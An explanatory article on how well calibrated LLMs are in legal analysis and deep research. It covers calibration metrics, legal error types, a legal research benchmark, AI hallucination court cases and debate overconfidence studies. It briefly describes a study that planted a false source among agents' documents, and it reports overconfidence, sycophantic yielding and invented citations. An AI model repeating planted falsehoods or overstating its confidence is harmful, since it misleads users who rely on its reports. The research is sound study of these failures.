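# Large language models in legal analysis and deep research: how well calibrated they need to be

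## Legal analysis, research agents and the meaning of calibration

Large language models are computer programs that learn statistical patterns from large amounts of text and use them to write new text. Lawyers and members of the public ask these models how the law applies to a set of facts. Analysts, scientists and shoppers ask them to research a question on the web and write a report. The answers read fluently whether or not they are right, so readers need some other sign of how far to trust them. One possible sign is the confidence the system states, as a figure ("80% likely") or a word ("probably"). This helps only if the stated confidence tracks how often the system is right, which statisticians call calibration.

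### What a legal analysis contains

American lawyers usually present a legal analysis in an office memorandum, in which they tell a colleague or client how a court would probably decide a question. According to *Checklist for the Memorandum* (Kotter, 2026), a guide from the Writing Center at Georgetown Law, the memorandum begins with the question, which includes the jurisdiction and the most important facts, followed by a brief answer, a full and neutral statement of the facts, the discussion, and a conclusion.

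Most of the analysis is in the discussion, where the writer collects authority (the statutes, rules and court decisions that support a legal proposition), draws a rule from it and applies the rule to the facts. Some authority is binding, meaning the court that decides the case has to follow it. According to Kotter's checklist, the writer should include all of the binding authority, evaluate both sides, and make a prediction while still admitting the weak points of their own case. A good memo therefore includes adverse authority, which supports the other side.

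Columbia Law School's *Organizing a Legal Discussion* (2024) works through an example about whether the Visual Artists Rights Act, a federal statute that protects certain artworks, covers a sculpture made of old shoes. The statute excludes advertising and promotional material but defines neither term. Two courts relied on dictionary definitions, and one held that even non-commercial promotion takes a work outside the Act. The sculpture promotes sustainability, so a court "will likely find" that the Act does not protect it.

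The client will act on that "likely", which is only as reliable as the search behind it. The artist's lawyer would presumably argue that plenty of art carries a message without promoting anything, and would look for a decision supporting that. If such a decision exists and the memo omits it, the prediction may be wrong even though the memo reads just as well.

### How a deep research agent works

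A deep research agent is a language model that plans, searches, reads and writes over many steps to answer a question or produce a report. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reduces its tools to three. A search tool takes a query and returns a ranked list of titles, web addresses and short extracts. A fetch tool takes an address and returns the text of the page. The third tool ends the run. The paper distinguishes agents that look for one specific fact from agents that build long reports, but both kinds use these tools, so this section calls them all deep research agents.

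An agent does research by using its tools in a loop. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that carries a "research state" from step to step, made up of its current plan, the evidence so far and its working notes. At each step, the model reads the state, chooses whether to plan, search, read, analyze or synthesize, and adds the result to the state. After the last step, it writes the report from what the state then contains. The full sequence of reasoning, tool calls and results is called the agent's trajectory.

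OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) announced one of the early commercial research agents, which took 5 to 30 minutes per question. OpenAI trained the model on hard browsing problems using reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and rewards strengthen what worked. The model learned to plan its steps and to backtrack. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a survey, reports that other systems have since settled on much the same design. It describes these agents as continuing until they can write the report with sufficient confidence.

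Confidence therefore matters inside the loop, before any reader sees a report. The agent has to judge whether its current line of search is worth continuing and whether it has found enough to stop. None of the three tools indicates when a line of search has reached a dead end, where it no longer brings the agent closer to a correct answer.

Errors that enter an agent's state early can also survive to the end. Zhu and colleagues planted a single false but credible-looking document among the sources available to several agents. The share of reports that endorsed its false conclusion rose from zero to 54.7% on average. Yet five models with search access had identified every planted document as misleading when asked to check them beforehand, and three of those models also powered agents in the experiment. The agents often failed to use this ability during a long task. A reader of the finished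 report sees only a documented conclusion. OpenAI conceded at launch that its own agent showed "weakness in confidence calibration" and often failed to convey uncertainty accurately.

### Why the two uses belong together

Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, argue that misplaced confidence can cause errors in both legal analysis and web research. A legal assistant that grows more confident in a flawed analysis may lead users to overlook crucial counterarguments, especially if they lack the expertise to notice the gap. A research agent that grows more confident in a flawed line of reasoning may persist with it despite contrary evidence. Lower, more accurate confidence would have prompted the user to check the other side instead of stopping too soon, and the agent to turn back instead of continuing too long.

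This is a reason to investigate rather than a finding. Prasad and Nguyen had ten models debate policy motions against one another and state their odds of winning. No model in the experiment advised on a legal question or searched the web, and Prasad and Nguyen encourage further tests on long tasks such as web search. Only evidence from legal work and from research agents can show how often either harm occurs and how severe it is.

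In *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make a similar case on broader grounds, listing legal research among the fields where miscalibration does serious harm. They argue that one misjudged decision by an agent affects everything it sees afterwards and can derail the whole task. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 included calibration curves, but they found no major model release since that explicitly evaluated calibration. A law firm or research group that wants to know how well calibrated a newer model is will usually have to measure it.

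### Calibration and how to measure it

Confidence here means the probability that a particular answer is right. A model can state its confidence when asked, and this stated confidence is the only kind most users see. An engineer can also compute confidence from the probabilities the model assigns to each word or word fragment as it writes, or someone can ask the model the same question repeatedly and measure how often the answers agree. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns against treating these signals as interchangeable, since a model may have well-calibrated word probabilities and poorly calibrated statements, or the reverse.

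Write $c$ for the confidence in an answer and $y$ for the outcome, with $y = 1$ if the answer is right and $y = 0$ if it is wrong. A system is perfectly calibrated if, for every level of confidence $p$ that it uses,

$$\Pr(y = 1 \mid c = p) = p.$$

When a calibrated system gives answers at 80% confidence, 80% of them are right. Calibration is a property of a set of answers rather than of any single answer. One wrong answer at 80% confidence does not prove that the system is faulty, because a calibrated system gets one in five of these answers wrong.

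Real systems depart from this ideal, often in a consistent direction. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models, most of them released in 2024 and 2025, on six sets of questions. The models stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time. But most models were underconfident on reading comprehension and science trivia. On the hardest version of a task about predicting lifespans, the models stated 34.2% where the true probability was 9.6%. Calibration on easy questions is therefore a poor guide to calibration on hard ones.

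Since overconfidence on some answers can cancel underconfidence on others, researchers usually sort the answers into groups with similar confidence before they compare. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap across the groups, weighted by size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m\bigr|.$$

Here $N$ is the number of answers, $n_m$ is the number in group $m$, $\text{acc}_m$ is the fraction of those answers that are correct, and $\text{conf}_m$ is their average confidence. A score of zero means perfect calibration.

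The Brier score does without groups. It takes the squared difference between confidence and outcome for each answer and averages them:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - y_i)^2.$$

Lower scores are better. An answer given with 90% confidence adds 0.01 to the sum if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong, so confident errors raise the score a lot.

Suppose a system answers 100 questions. It states 90% on 50 of them and gets 35 right. It states 60% on the other 50 and gets 30 right. In the first group 70% of the answers are right, a gap of 0.20; in the second group confidence and accuracy agree. The ECE is

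$$0.5 \times 0.20 + 0.5 \times 0 = 0.10.$$

For the Brier score, the 90% group contributes $35 \times 0.01 + 15 \times 0.81 = 12.5$ and the 60% group contributes $30 \times 0.16 + 20 \times 0.36 = 12$. Dividing the total of 24.5 by the 100 answers gives 0.245.

Another property, discrimination, is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. Perfect separation gives 1 and random ranking gives 0.5. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a system that stated 9% and 6% in place of 90% and 60% would have the same AUROC but a very poor ECE. In the example above, the AUROC is about 0.55, barely better than chance.

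### Perfectly calibrated and no help

A system that also gets 65 of the 100 questions right, but states 65% confidence every time, is perfectly calibrated by this definition. All its answers fall into one group with 65% confidence and 65% accuracy, so the ECE is zero. But the confidence scores don't help a lawyer with time to check 40 of the 100 answers choose which 40 to check. A lawyer who picks at random can expect to find 14 of the 35 errors.

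A third system with the same accuracy assigns 95% confidence to 60 answers, of which 57 are right, and 20% to the other 40, of which 8 are right. Its ECE is also zero, but the lawyer will find 32 of the 35 errors by checking the 40 low-confidence answers.

| What the system states | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | Errors found in 40 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on half, 60% on half | 0.10 | 0.245 | 0.55 | 16 |
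| 65% on every answer | 0 | 0.228 | 0.50 | 14 |
| 95% on 60 answers, 20% on 40 | 0 | 0.093 | 0.90 | 32 |

The constant system beats the overconfident one on both ECE and Brier score, although it is slightly worse at pointing to errors. A decomposition of the Brier score that the meteorologist Allan Murphy published in 1973, and that Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, recommend keeping in mind for language models, explains why:

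$$\text{Brier} = \text{reliability error} - \text{resolution} + \text{base-rate term}.$$

Reliability error measures miscalibration. Resolution measures how far the accuracy of each group departs from overall accuracy, so it is higher when a system separates its more accurate answers from its less accurate ones. The base-rate term depends only on overall accuracy and is 0.2275 for all three systems. The overconfident system has a reliability error of 0.02, which its resolution of 0.0025 offsets only slightly. The constant system has zero reliability error and zero resolution. The third system has a resolution of 0.135.

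For this reason, *CALIBER* (2026), a paper on training models to estimate their confidence, reports AUROC and the Brier score alongside ECE. A buyer cannot tell from a low ECE alone whether a product resembles the second or third row of the table.

Models vary their stated confidence less than one might expect. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models for their confidence on a scale from 0 to 100 and found that each model's three most frequent scores made up 78% to 92% of its ratings. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of 100 on 68% of the questions and was right on 79% of those. The scores still helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones, with AUROC ranging from 0.74 to 0.88 across the six models.

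The problem also appears when researchers compare sources of confidence. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared stated confidence, a score based on behavioral consensus and a score read from the model's internal workings. Their ECEs were between 0.036 and 0.043, too close to distinguish in that study. ECE therefore gave no reason to prefer the consensus score, even though that score had more than twice the resolution of stated confidence.

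### Abstention

Discrimination matters most when a system is allowed to abstain, either by declining a question or by passing it to a person. The simplest rule is to answer only when $c \geq \gamma$, where $\gamma$ is a fixed threshold. Coverage is the share of questions the system answers, and the error rate is the share of those answers that are wrong. With a threshold of 50%, the third system in the table answers 60 questions and gets 3 wrong, so its error rate falls from 35% to 5%, but it also withholds 8 right answers. The constant system can only answer everything or nothing. The best threshold depends on how serious an error is and how burdensome a referral is, which differ between a court filing and a background report.

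Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, simulated a well-calibrated model with an error rate of 25% and an AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, of 0.71. To bring its error rate down to 5% by abstaining, the model had to discard 52% of its right answers. A law office that held such a system to a 5% error rate would get no answer to about half of the questions the system had right. At an AUROC of 0.85, the model still lost about 28% of its right answers, and the loss became negligible only from 0.95 upward. Published AUROCs on factual questions mostly lie between 0.70 and 0.85.

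## What a missed counterargument or authority costs in legal work

An error rate counts every wrong answer equally, but in legal work some wrong answers stay hidden much longer than others. A lawyer can catch some in a minute. Opposing counsel may be the first to notice others, and some are never found.

### Four kinds of error

The crudest error is citing a court decision that does not exist. *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York injury suit against an airline, made the problem famous in 2023. Two lawyers filed a brief citing at least six decisions that ChatGPT had made up, and the judge fined them and their firm $5,000, according to Charlotin's online database, *AI Hallucination Cases*. Anyone can catch an invented case by looking it up. *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes free software that checks every citation in a brief against more than 18 million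 citations in CourtListener, a public archive of court opinions, and flags the ones it cannot find.

A lawyer can also cite a real authority for a point it does not support. Looking up the citation won't reveal the error, because the case exists. Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* warns that such a case will also pass a check in a citator, a service that tracks whether later courts have overturned or weakened a decision, and that a quick skim may confirm that the case concerns a related area of law. Someone has to read the opinion to catch the error. Language models are prone to this error when they are not given the right case. When Demir (2026) removed the correct option from multiple-choice questions about what a cited case had decided, in *Commit or Abstain?*, most models usually chose a wrong one.

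Even lawyers who know about AI errors can fail to fix them. In *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware dispute over legal fees, the defendants told the court in January 2026 that the plaintiffs' brief contained fabricated quotations and invented legal propositions. The plaintiffs' counsel admitted revising the brief with AI and filed a correction. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* that the correction removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate descriptions of the cases. Brinsa adds that the lawyer responsible chaired the firm's AI subcommittee and had to pay $2,500 personally.

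An outdated rule comes from a real case that supports the point but that a later court has overturned, or from a statute that the legislature has since rewritten. Citators catch most outdated rules, though Hicks notes that the commercial ones come with paid research subscriptions.

The remaining error is omission, where the writer leaves out an exception or adverse authority that a correct answer needed. None of the checks described so far will find it, because each starts from a citation or sentence on the page. The cited cases may all exist, support the points made and remain good law. To find what is missing, a reader has to know it already or redo the search, which is the work the user hoped to avoid.

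Hicks describes a similar error, in which an argument subtly hurts the client. Harvey, a company that sells AI to law firms, tested AI-written briefs and found that even the strongest models sometimes dropped good arguments from earlier filings or conceded points unnecessarily. The only safeguard Hicks offers against these mistakes is a lawyer who knows the client and the case.

### A memo with nothing false in it

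Suppose a café owner rents a shop under a lease that lets the tenant renew for five years by sending written notice by certified mail before March 31. On March 1 the tenant emails the landlord to renew, then asks a lawyer whether the email is enough.

The lawyer has a research tool draft a memo. The memo cites a state statute under which an email counts as a writing, and two appellate decisions that accepted emailed notice under supply contracts that called for a letter. It concludes that a court would probably uphold the renewal. The authorities are real and current, and the memo describes them accurately. But it omits a state supreme court decision that requires commercial tenants to give notice of renewal by exactly the method named in the lease.

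If the memo had included that decision, the owner would have sent a certified letter for a few dollars, with four weeks to spare. Instead, the March 31 deadline passes without one. The landlord, who has meanwhile found a tenant who will pay more, refuses to renew. The owner either loses the shop or keeps it at the higher rent, and pays for a lawsuit in both cases. Finding the decision in April does not help, because the deadline has passed.

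The lawyer now faces a malpractice claim, a client's suit for professional negligence. Showing that every citation in the memo is accurate is a weak defense, because the client's complaint is about a case the memo never mentioned.

The outcome in court depends largely on whether the landlord's lawyer finds the supreme court's decision. If the lawyer finds it, the owner loses. If both sides used similar tools and missed it, the judge has to find it without their help or will rule against binding precedent. An appeal may undo that ruling at further expense, or the ruling may stand and other lawyers may start to cite it.

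Courts expect opponents to catch each other's errors. The ABA Journal reports that in *Nuvola v. Wright*, a county court in Minneapolis found it "troubling" that a lawyer had not checked an opponent's citations, which turned out to be fictitious. The court objected to being left as the last line of defense. A case missing from a brief is harder to catch, because the landlord's lawyer has no citation to check, only a sense that there should be something on the other side.

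For the memo's "probably" to be calibrated, the tool would have had to allow for decisions that its search might have missed.

### The duty to disclose adverse authority

American lawyers must tell courts about some of the law that hurts their case. The American Bar Association (ABA) publishes model rules of professional conduct, which states adopt in their own versions. ABA Journal's *Lawyers have a duty to disclose adverse legal authority* explains that Model Rule 3.3(a)(2) forbids a lawyer from knowingly withholding legal authority from a court when that authority comes from the controlling jurisdiction, it is directly adverse to the client's position, and opposing counsel has not disclosed it.

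Bayer (2008) points out in *The Duty of Candor* that "authority" includes statutes, ordinances, regulations and administrative rulings as well as court decisions. The word "controlling" narrows the duty to disclose it. In an ethics opinion on whether lawyers must report rulings by courts of equal or lower rank, the North Carolina State Bar limited the duty to authority that controls the court hearing the case, and left it to the lawyer to work out which authority that is. An official comment to the rule, which the Nebraska Judicial Branch reproduces, adds that a lawyer need not give a disinterested account of the law. A brief can therefore be much more one-sided than an office memo, provided that it does not hide a binding decision that goes directly against the client.

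Lawyers may wrongly decide that they need not disclose an adverse decision because it is distinguishable, meaning that its facts differ enough for it not to apply. In a scenario from the Federal Bar Association's *The FBA Ethics Minute*, lawyers don't mention an appellate decision for this reason. The case settles, with their firm paying part of the settlement, and the court later rejects their excuse. They could have cited the decision and argued that it did not apply.

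For AI-assisted research, the important condition is that the lawyer knows of the authority. The café owner's lawyer had never heard of the supreme court's decision, so she did not break Rule 3.3(a)(2) by relying on the incomplete memo, though she may well have breached other duties, including competence and the duty to verify AI output. If she comes across the decision the night before the hearing and the landlord's lawyer has not cited it, she must disclose it, even though it will probably lose her the case. The rule was not designed for decisions that neither side found. If anything, a tool that is bad at finding adverse authority makes the duty apply less often.

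Enforcement also seems patchy. The ABA described the duty in an ethics opinion as early as 1949, but the Tennessee Bar Association (2018) wrote that many lawyers ignore the rule or have never heard of it, and that relatively little case law addresses it.

### Legal Research Bench

*Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026), from the AI evaluation company Vals AI, comes closest to measuring omissions. It tested thirteen models released between February and June 2026 on 413 open-ended questions about American law.

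Fifteen practicing attorneys, with an average of 15 years of experience, wrote and reviewed the questions. Each question took about four hours of attorney time. The attorneys invented new facts so that a model could not simply remember the answer, and they kept only questions on which attorneys could be expected to agree. In one published example, a Virginia trucking company picks out two refrigerated trailers and leases them through a finance company. The compressors fail, the manufacturer goes bankrupt, and the trucking company stops paying. Under Virginia's special rules for finance leases like this one, a business has to keep paying once it has accepted the goods. A memo that overlooked those rules and applied ordinary lease law could easily reach the opposite conclusion.

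Each model worked as an agent that could search the web, open pages, search and read case law in CourtListener, query the documents it had already collected, and submit an answer. It had up to three hours per question, but 95% of runs finished within about 50 minutes.

For each question, the attorneys listed the criteria that a correct answer must meet, 9.4 on average. Each criterion is worth one, two or three points, and at least one three-point criterion covers the central legal conclusion. Drozdov and colleagues count an answer as correct only if it meets every criterion and cites no invalid web address. The all-pass rate is the share of answers that are correct by this standard. They also report partial credit, a secondary measure, which is the share of available points that a model earned.

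GPT-5.4, a language model, graded the answers. To check its reliability, Drozdov and colleagues had three attorneys and three candidate models grade the same 341 criteria, taken from 45 answers to 15 questions. GPT-5.4 agreed with the majority of the attorneys on 87.4% of the criteria, while the attorneys' agreement with one another was 83.4%. On whether a whole answer passed, GPT-5.4 matched the majority 86.7% of the time, compared with a human baseline of 87.9%. It was slightly stricter than the attorneys, so the published pass rates are probably a little low. The sample is small, but there is no sign that the grader is the main reason for the results below.

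| Model | All-pass rate | Partial credit | All-pass rate without tools | Tool calls per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 42.9% | 85.4% | 8.7% | 28.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.0% | 83.4% | 6.8% | 66.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 38.5% | 85.6% | 7.3% | 52.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 20.8% | 75.4% | 6.5% | 21.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 15.5% | 75.3% | 2.9% | 112.3 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 12.6% | 68.0% | 2.2% | 94.4 |

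The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, earned 85.4% of the available points and gave a fully correct answer to 42.9% of the questions. Some gap of this kind follows from the arithmetic. If a model met each of nine criteria with a probability of 0.854, independently of the others, it would meet all nine only

$$0.854^{9} \approx 0.24$$

of the time. Opus 4.8 did better than that, presumably because its misses bunch together on the hard questions. The number of criteria matters too: across all the models, the all-pass rate was 41.8% on questions with six criteria or fewer and 15.2% on those with thirteen or more.

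Most answers that fail all-pass grading have more than trivial gaps. Models missed at least one three-point criterion on 29.5% of questions, which accounts for about 41% of all failures. In another 4.3% of runs, the answer met every criterion and failed only because of a bad source. A lawyer who checked only the main conclusion would approve the remaining failed answers, roughly 39% of all answers. Their central points are right, but something smaller is wrong or missing, often a particular statute, a controlling authority or an interpretation that the attorneys considered necessary.

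The published results do not separate criteria that a model got wrong from criteria it never addressed, so they give no exact rate of omission. The trailer question does provide some evidence of omission. Opus 4.8 cited eight authorities, all of which checked out, and missed one of the twelve criteria. Kimi K2.6 made 174 tool calls and met all twelve criteria, but failed because it cited no authority.

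Counterarguments matter most where authorities conflict, and the models did worse there. Their average all-pass rate was 20.4% on questions that required them to reconcile several authorities, some of them conflicting, compared with 29.9% on the rest. Every model showed this gap. Longer lists of criteria cannot explain it, because the reconciliation questions had slightly fewer criteria than the others (9.0 against 9.5), and the gap shrank but remained when Drozdov and colleagues controlled for the number of criteria and sources.

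It is less clear which kind of conflict causes the trouble. The pass rate was 25.6% on the 25 questions about conflicting precedent, close to the overall average of 27.2%, and 17.9% on the 27 questions about whether courts agree or disagree. With so few questions, the uncertainty ranges for these two rates overlap heavily. Outdated rules do not appear to be a special weakness. The pass rate was 28.7% on questions that depended on whether a rule was still good law or how it had changed.

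Taking more turns did not reliably improve results. Opus 4.8 took the fewest turns of any model, and Kimi K2.6 took the most. Removing tools, however, lowered the average all-pass rate by 22.5 percentage points. According to Drozdov and colleagues, the stronger agents spent their effort reading and verifying authority, while weaker ones kept searching.

The answers were also long. The attorneys' model answers average 536 words, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote about 2,320. Much of the extra length was headings, background and undisputed legal elements. A lawyer who reads four pages of careful treatment of uncontested points might understandably assume that the answer covers all the contested ones too.

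No lawyers took this test under all-pass grading, so the results don't show whether they would do better. Legal Tech Monitor's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reported that in an earlier Vals AI study of legal research, three legal AI products and ChatGPT scored within four points of each other and were more accurate than lawyers doing traditional research. The new questions also all have objective answers, so they leave out the strategy and judgment that take up much of a lawyer's day. Drozdov and colleagues did not ask the models how confident they were, so the results show how often the answers are complete but not whether the models could identify the incomplete ones.

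Newer models have improved. On the live leaderboard of Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* (2026), Gemini 4 Carbon led on November 5, 2026 with an all-pass rate of 55.77%, followed by Muse Spark 1.3 Max, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 55.29%. The percentages are consistent with a 208-question portion of the benchmark, where 0.48 points is one question, so the four are effectively tied. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.75%, so scores rose about 12 points in a few months. Even the best models still gave incomplete or wrong answers to more than four questions in ten. Newer models are also not always better, since GPT-6 Astra scored 39.42%, slightly below GPT-5.5.

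Performance also depends heavily on the area of law. The highest pass rate was 80% in health law and 45.5% in family law, although the leaderboard has only 22 family law questions. The leaderboard breaks down results by question type only for fourteen older models, none of them current leaders, so it doesn't show whether the leaders still struggle with conflicting authority.

A firm should also hesitate to choose a tool based on one benchmark. In Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1*, a second legal test with all-pass grading, the best model completed 27.08% of the tasks in November 2026. Gemini 4 Carbon came tenth, completing 17.50%.

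### The court record

Some of these errors end up in court. Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, started the database of AI hallucination cases in April 2025 to find out whether they were a problem. By November 23, 2026, it held 2,334 cases from dozens of countries, according to Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. Most involve people who represented themselves, but Hicks counts more than 800 with licensed lawyers.

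Many of these cases involve errors besides invented decisions. Demir found that 933 of the 2,203 matters in the database on October 19, or about 42%, involved a real authority cited for a proposition it did not support. In February 2026, the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit observed that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or statements of law (Calvert, 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*).

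Lawyers who file briefs with false citations can face severe penalties. On November 24, 2026, the Supreme Court of Ohio indefinitely suspended a Cleveland lawyer who had cited four nonexistent cases and misrepresented seven real ones in a federal suit against the city (Court News Ohio, *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations*, 2026). The city's lawyers could not find the four cases and told the court. When the court ordered her to produce them, she submitted 1,395 pages of case law that did not include them, and she admitted using AI only when the judge questioned her. The federal court fined her $7,500. The suspension also rested on other violations, including her neglect of a roofing dispute that led to a $625,000 malpractice judgment, so it does not show how severely fake citations alone would be punished.

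A federal judge in Massachusetts removed a California lawyer from an insurance case over inaccurate and fictitious citations and holdings in three filings. The lawyer must also pay up to $10,000 of the other side's legal costs, according to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*. Such errors also take up courts' time. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported that judges have complained of being distracted from the merits of the cases before them.

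The number of cases may now be falling. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. He attributes the decline mainly to better models and tools, and told Robert that there are not that many cases, all things considered.

That may be right about invented citations, but the database cannot support the same conclusion about omissions. Charlotin includes a matter when a court has found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated content, with a few exceptions for judicial decisions in which someone alleged the use of AI. An omitted adverse case is not hallucinated content, and if nobody notices the omission, no court will write about it. If research tools stopped inventing cases but kept missing them at the present rate, the count would drop sharply and the café owner's lawyer would be no better off. The database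 also excludes advice that never reaches a court, which is what most office memos contain.

The database doesn't give a rate either. *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, published by Clio, a company that sells software to law firms, estimates one by dividing about 955 documented American cases by the roughly 40 million filed since January 2023, which comes to one in 41,000. Clio concedes that the figure covers only the hallucinations that somebody caught. The 40 million also includes an unknown number of lawsuits in which nobody used AI. A lawyer would want to know the share of AI-assisted filings that contain a serious error, but nobody has the data to calculate it.

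Tests of the tools give much higher rates. The best-known result comes from Varun Magesh and colleagues, who found that commercial legal research tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries, a range that UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) still quotes. These tools use retrieval-augmented generation, which means they search a collection of legal documents and then have the model write from the results. Vendors had marketed some of them as free of hallucinations. The study was published in a journal in 2025 but first circulated in 2024, so it describes products at least two years old and is no guide to what a firm would buy today.

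Demir cites a 2026 comparison of eight generations of ChatGPT models in which the rate of hallucinated citations did not fall consistently, and GPT-5.1 did worse than the best version from mid-2024. This seems to conflict with Charlotin's explanation for the decline, although the comparison may not include the newest models, and lawyers may have become more careful. But some lawyers still do not check AI output. In October 2026, a federal court in New York reviewed filings whose author admitted taking legal propositions from an AI tool on Westlaw, a major commercial research service, without confirming them.

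## Whether models lower their confidence when they meet a counterargument

The café owner's lawyer needed the research tool to find the supreme court's decision and then lower its confidence in its answer. Anyone can test the second ability separately by asking a model for an answer and a probability, showing it the strongest opposing case, asking for the probability again, and judging whether the change was warranted.

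### How far confidence should move

The last step is the hard one, because a good counterargument should lower confidence and a bad one should not. What matters is how much more likely the opposing material would be to turn up if the answer were wrong. Write $p_0$ for the confidence before and $p_1$ for the confidence after. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives

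$$\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} = \frac{p_0}{1-p_0} \times \frac{\Pr(\text{opposing case} \mid \text{answer right})}{\Pr(\text{opposing case} \mid \text{answer wrong})}.$$

Suppose the tool states 80% confidence (odds of 4 to 1) that emailed notice is enough. It then reads a trial court decision that rejected emailed notice. If such a decision is twice as likely to exist when the tool is wrong, the odds fall to 2 to 1 and the confidence to 67%. A binding decision against emailed notice on the same facts should take the confidence close to zero. A competent advocate or a language model can write a fluent argument for either side of almost any question, so fluency alone should hardly change the tool's confidence. If a thorough search for adverse decisions finds none, confidence should rise a little.

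*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tests how models respond to two kinds of message. The first is a user's objection that offers nothing new, and a model that gives up a right answer because of it shows unsupported yielding. The second is relevant evidence, and a model that corrects a wrong answer after reading it shows rational updating. A good system rarely yields and usually updates, so a test needs both kinds of message.

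Measuring a model's confidence once doesn't show how much a counterargument would change it. In *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026), nine open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download) estimated the chance of a yes-or-no event, and the same prediction could rest on very different amounts of evidence. When the researchers told a model the event's rate, later evidence did not change its answer at all under one form of the question. Under another form, the stated rate counted for as much as 54 observations. Two tools that both state 80% may therefore change their estimates by quite different amounts when given the same adverse case.

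### Ten models in debate

Prasad and Nguyen ran a version of this test in 60 debates between different models. They took six policy motions from the World Schools Debating Championships and changed them to make clear what each side had to prove. Each debate had three rounds. Both models wrote their opening speeches without seeing the other's. In the rebuttal, each had to quote and answer the opponent's exact claims, and in the final speech each had to weigh the two cases against each other.

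After each speech, the model privately bet between 0 and 100 on its own victory and explained the bet. It had not yet seen the opponent's speech from that round, so it placed the first bet before seeing any opposing speech, the second after seeing one, and the last after seeing two. The average bet rose from 72.9% to 77.7% and then to 83.3%. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides' final bets were above 75%.

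Exactly one side wins each debate, so calibrated debaters must average 50% in every round, whatever they have read. The two sides' probabilities of winning should therefore add up to 100% on average, but by the end they added up to about 167%. Prasad and Nguyen call it logically impossible for both sides to be so confident, which is slightly too strong for a particular debate. Each model had just written a speech that the other had not read, and two forecasters with different information can both reasonably favor their own side.

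In a debate between different models, the stronger one has some reason to be confident. To remove differences in skill, Prasad and Nguyen also had each model debate a copy of itself under three conditions. In the first, they told the models that the opponent was equally capable. In the second, they added that the chance of winning was exactly 50%. In the third, each side could see the other's bets.

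| Debate | Opening bet | Rebuttal bet | Final bet | Both sides above 75% at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9% | 77.7% | 83.3% | 61.7% |
| Copies, told they are equal | 64.1% | 69.1% | 75.2% | 35.0% |
| Copies, told the chance is 50% | 50.0% | 55.8% | 57.1% | 0% |
| Copies, bets visible | 63.5% | 69.4% | 74.2% | 33.3% |

A model debating a copy of itself has no advantage in skill, yet average confidence in winning still rose by about 11 percentage points during these debates. When the models were told that their chance of winning was 50%, their average confidence started at exactly 50% but still rose by 7 points. For a legal question, nobody can give the model the right probability beforehand, because that is what the user wants to find out.

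Human debaters are overconfident too. Prasad and Nguyen cite a 2007 study in which American college debaters put their chance of winning at 65% on average. The students' estimates varied far more than the models', which might mean the students paid more attention to the particular debate.

### How far the result carries

The ten models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, all from early 2025 and now several generations old. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the experiment on 2026 models, so the size of the effect today is unknown.

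The judging was unreliable. Different AI judges reached different verdicts on the same debate, a single judge could reach different verdicts on identical debates, and the side opposing the motion won about 70% of the time. The argument from averages still shows that the bets were too high, because it doesn't depend on the verdicts. But without reliable verdicts, nobody can tell whether the more confident side was more likely to win.

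A more serious objection is that the models were assigned a side to defend. A model that has just written three speeches for a motion may keep the advocate's tone when it bets, whereas a client who asks for an analysis doesn't assign it a side. Two later experiments without assigned sides had conflicting results. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), models read findings for or against a scientific hypothesis, such as the claim that a drug increases a gene's activity. On average, every model raised its probability after supporting findings and lowered it after refuting ones, though by very different amounts.

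In *CRAwDAD* (2025), two models answered questions about cause and effect and then debated their disagreements. A model's confidence did not fall when it defended its answer against criticism, and it often rose when the model switched to its opponent's answer. Both models were also more likely to switch when the opponent stated higher confidence. Models may respond more readily to a finding than to a critic, or they may keep their confidence because they have already committed to an answer. A legal tool is in a similar position when it meets an objection to a memo it has drafted.

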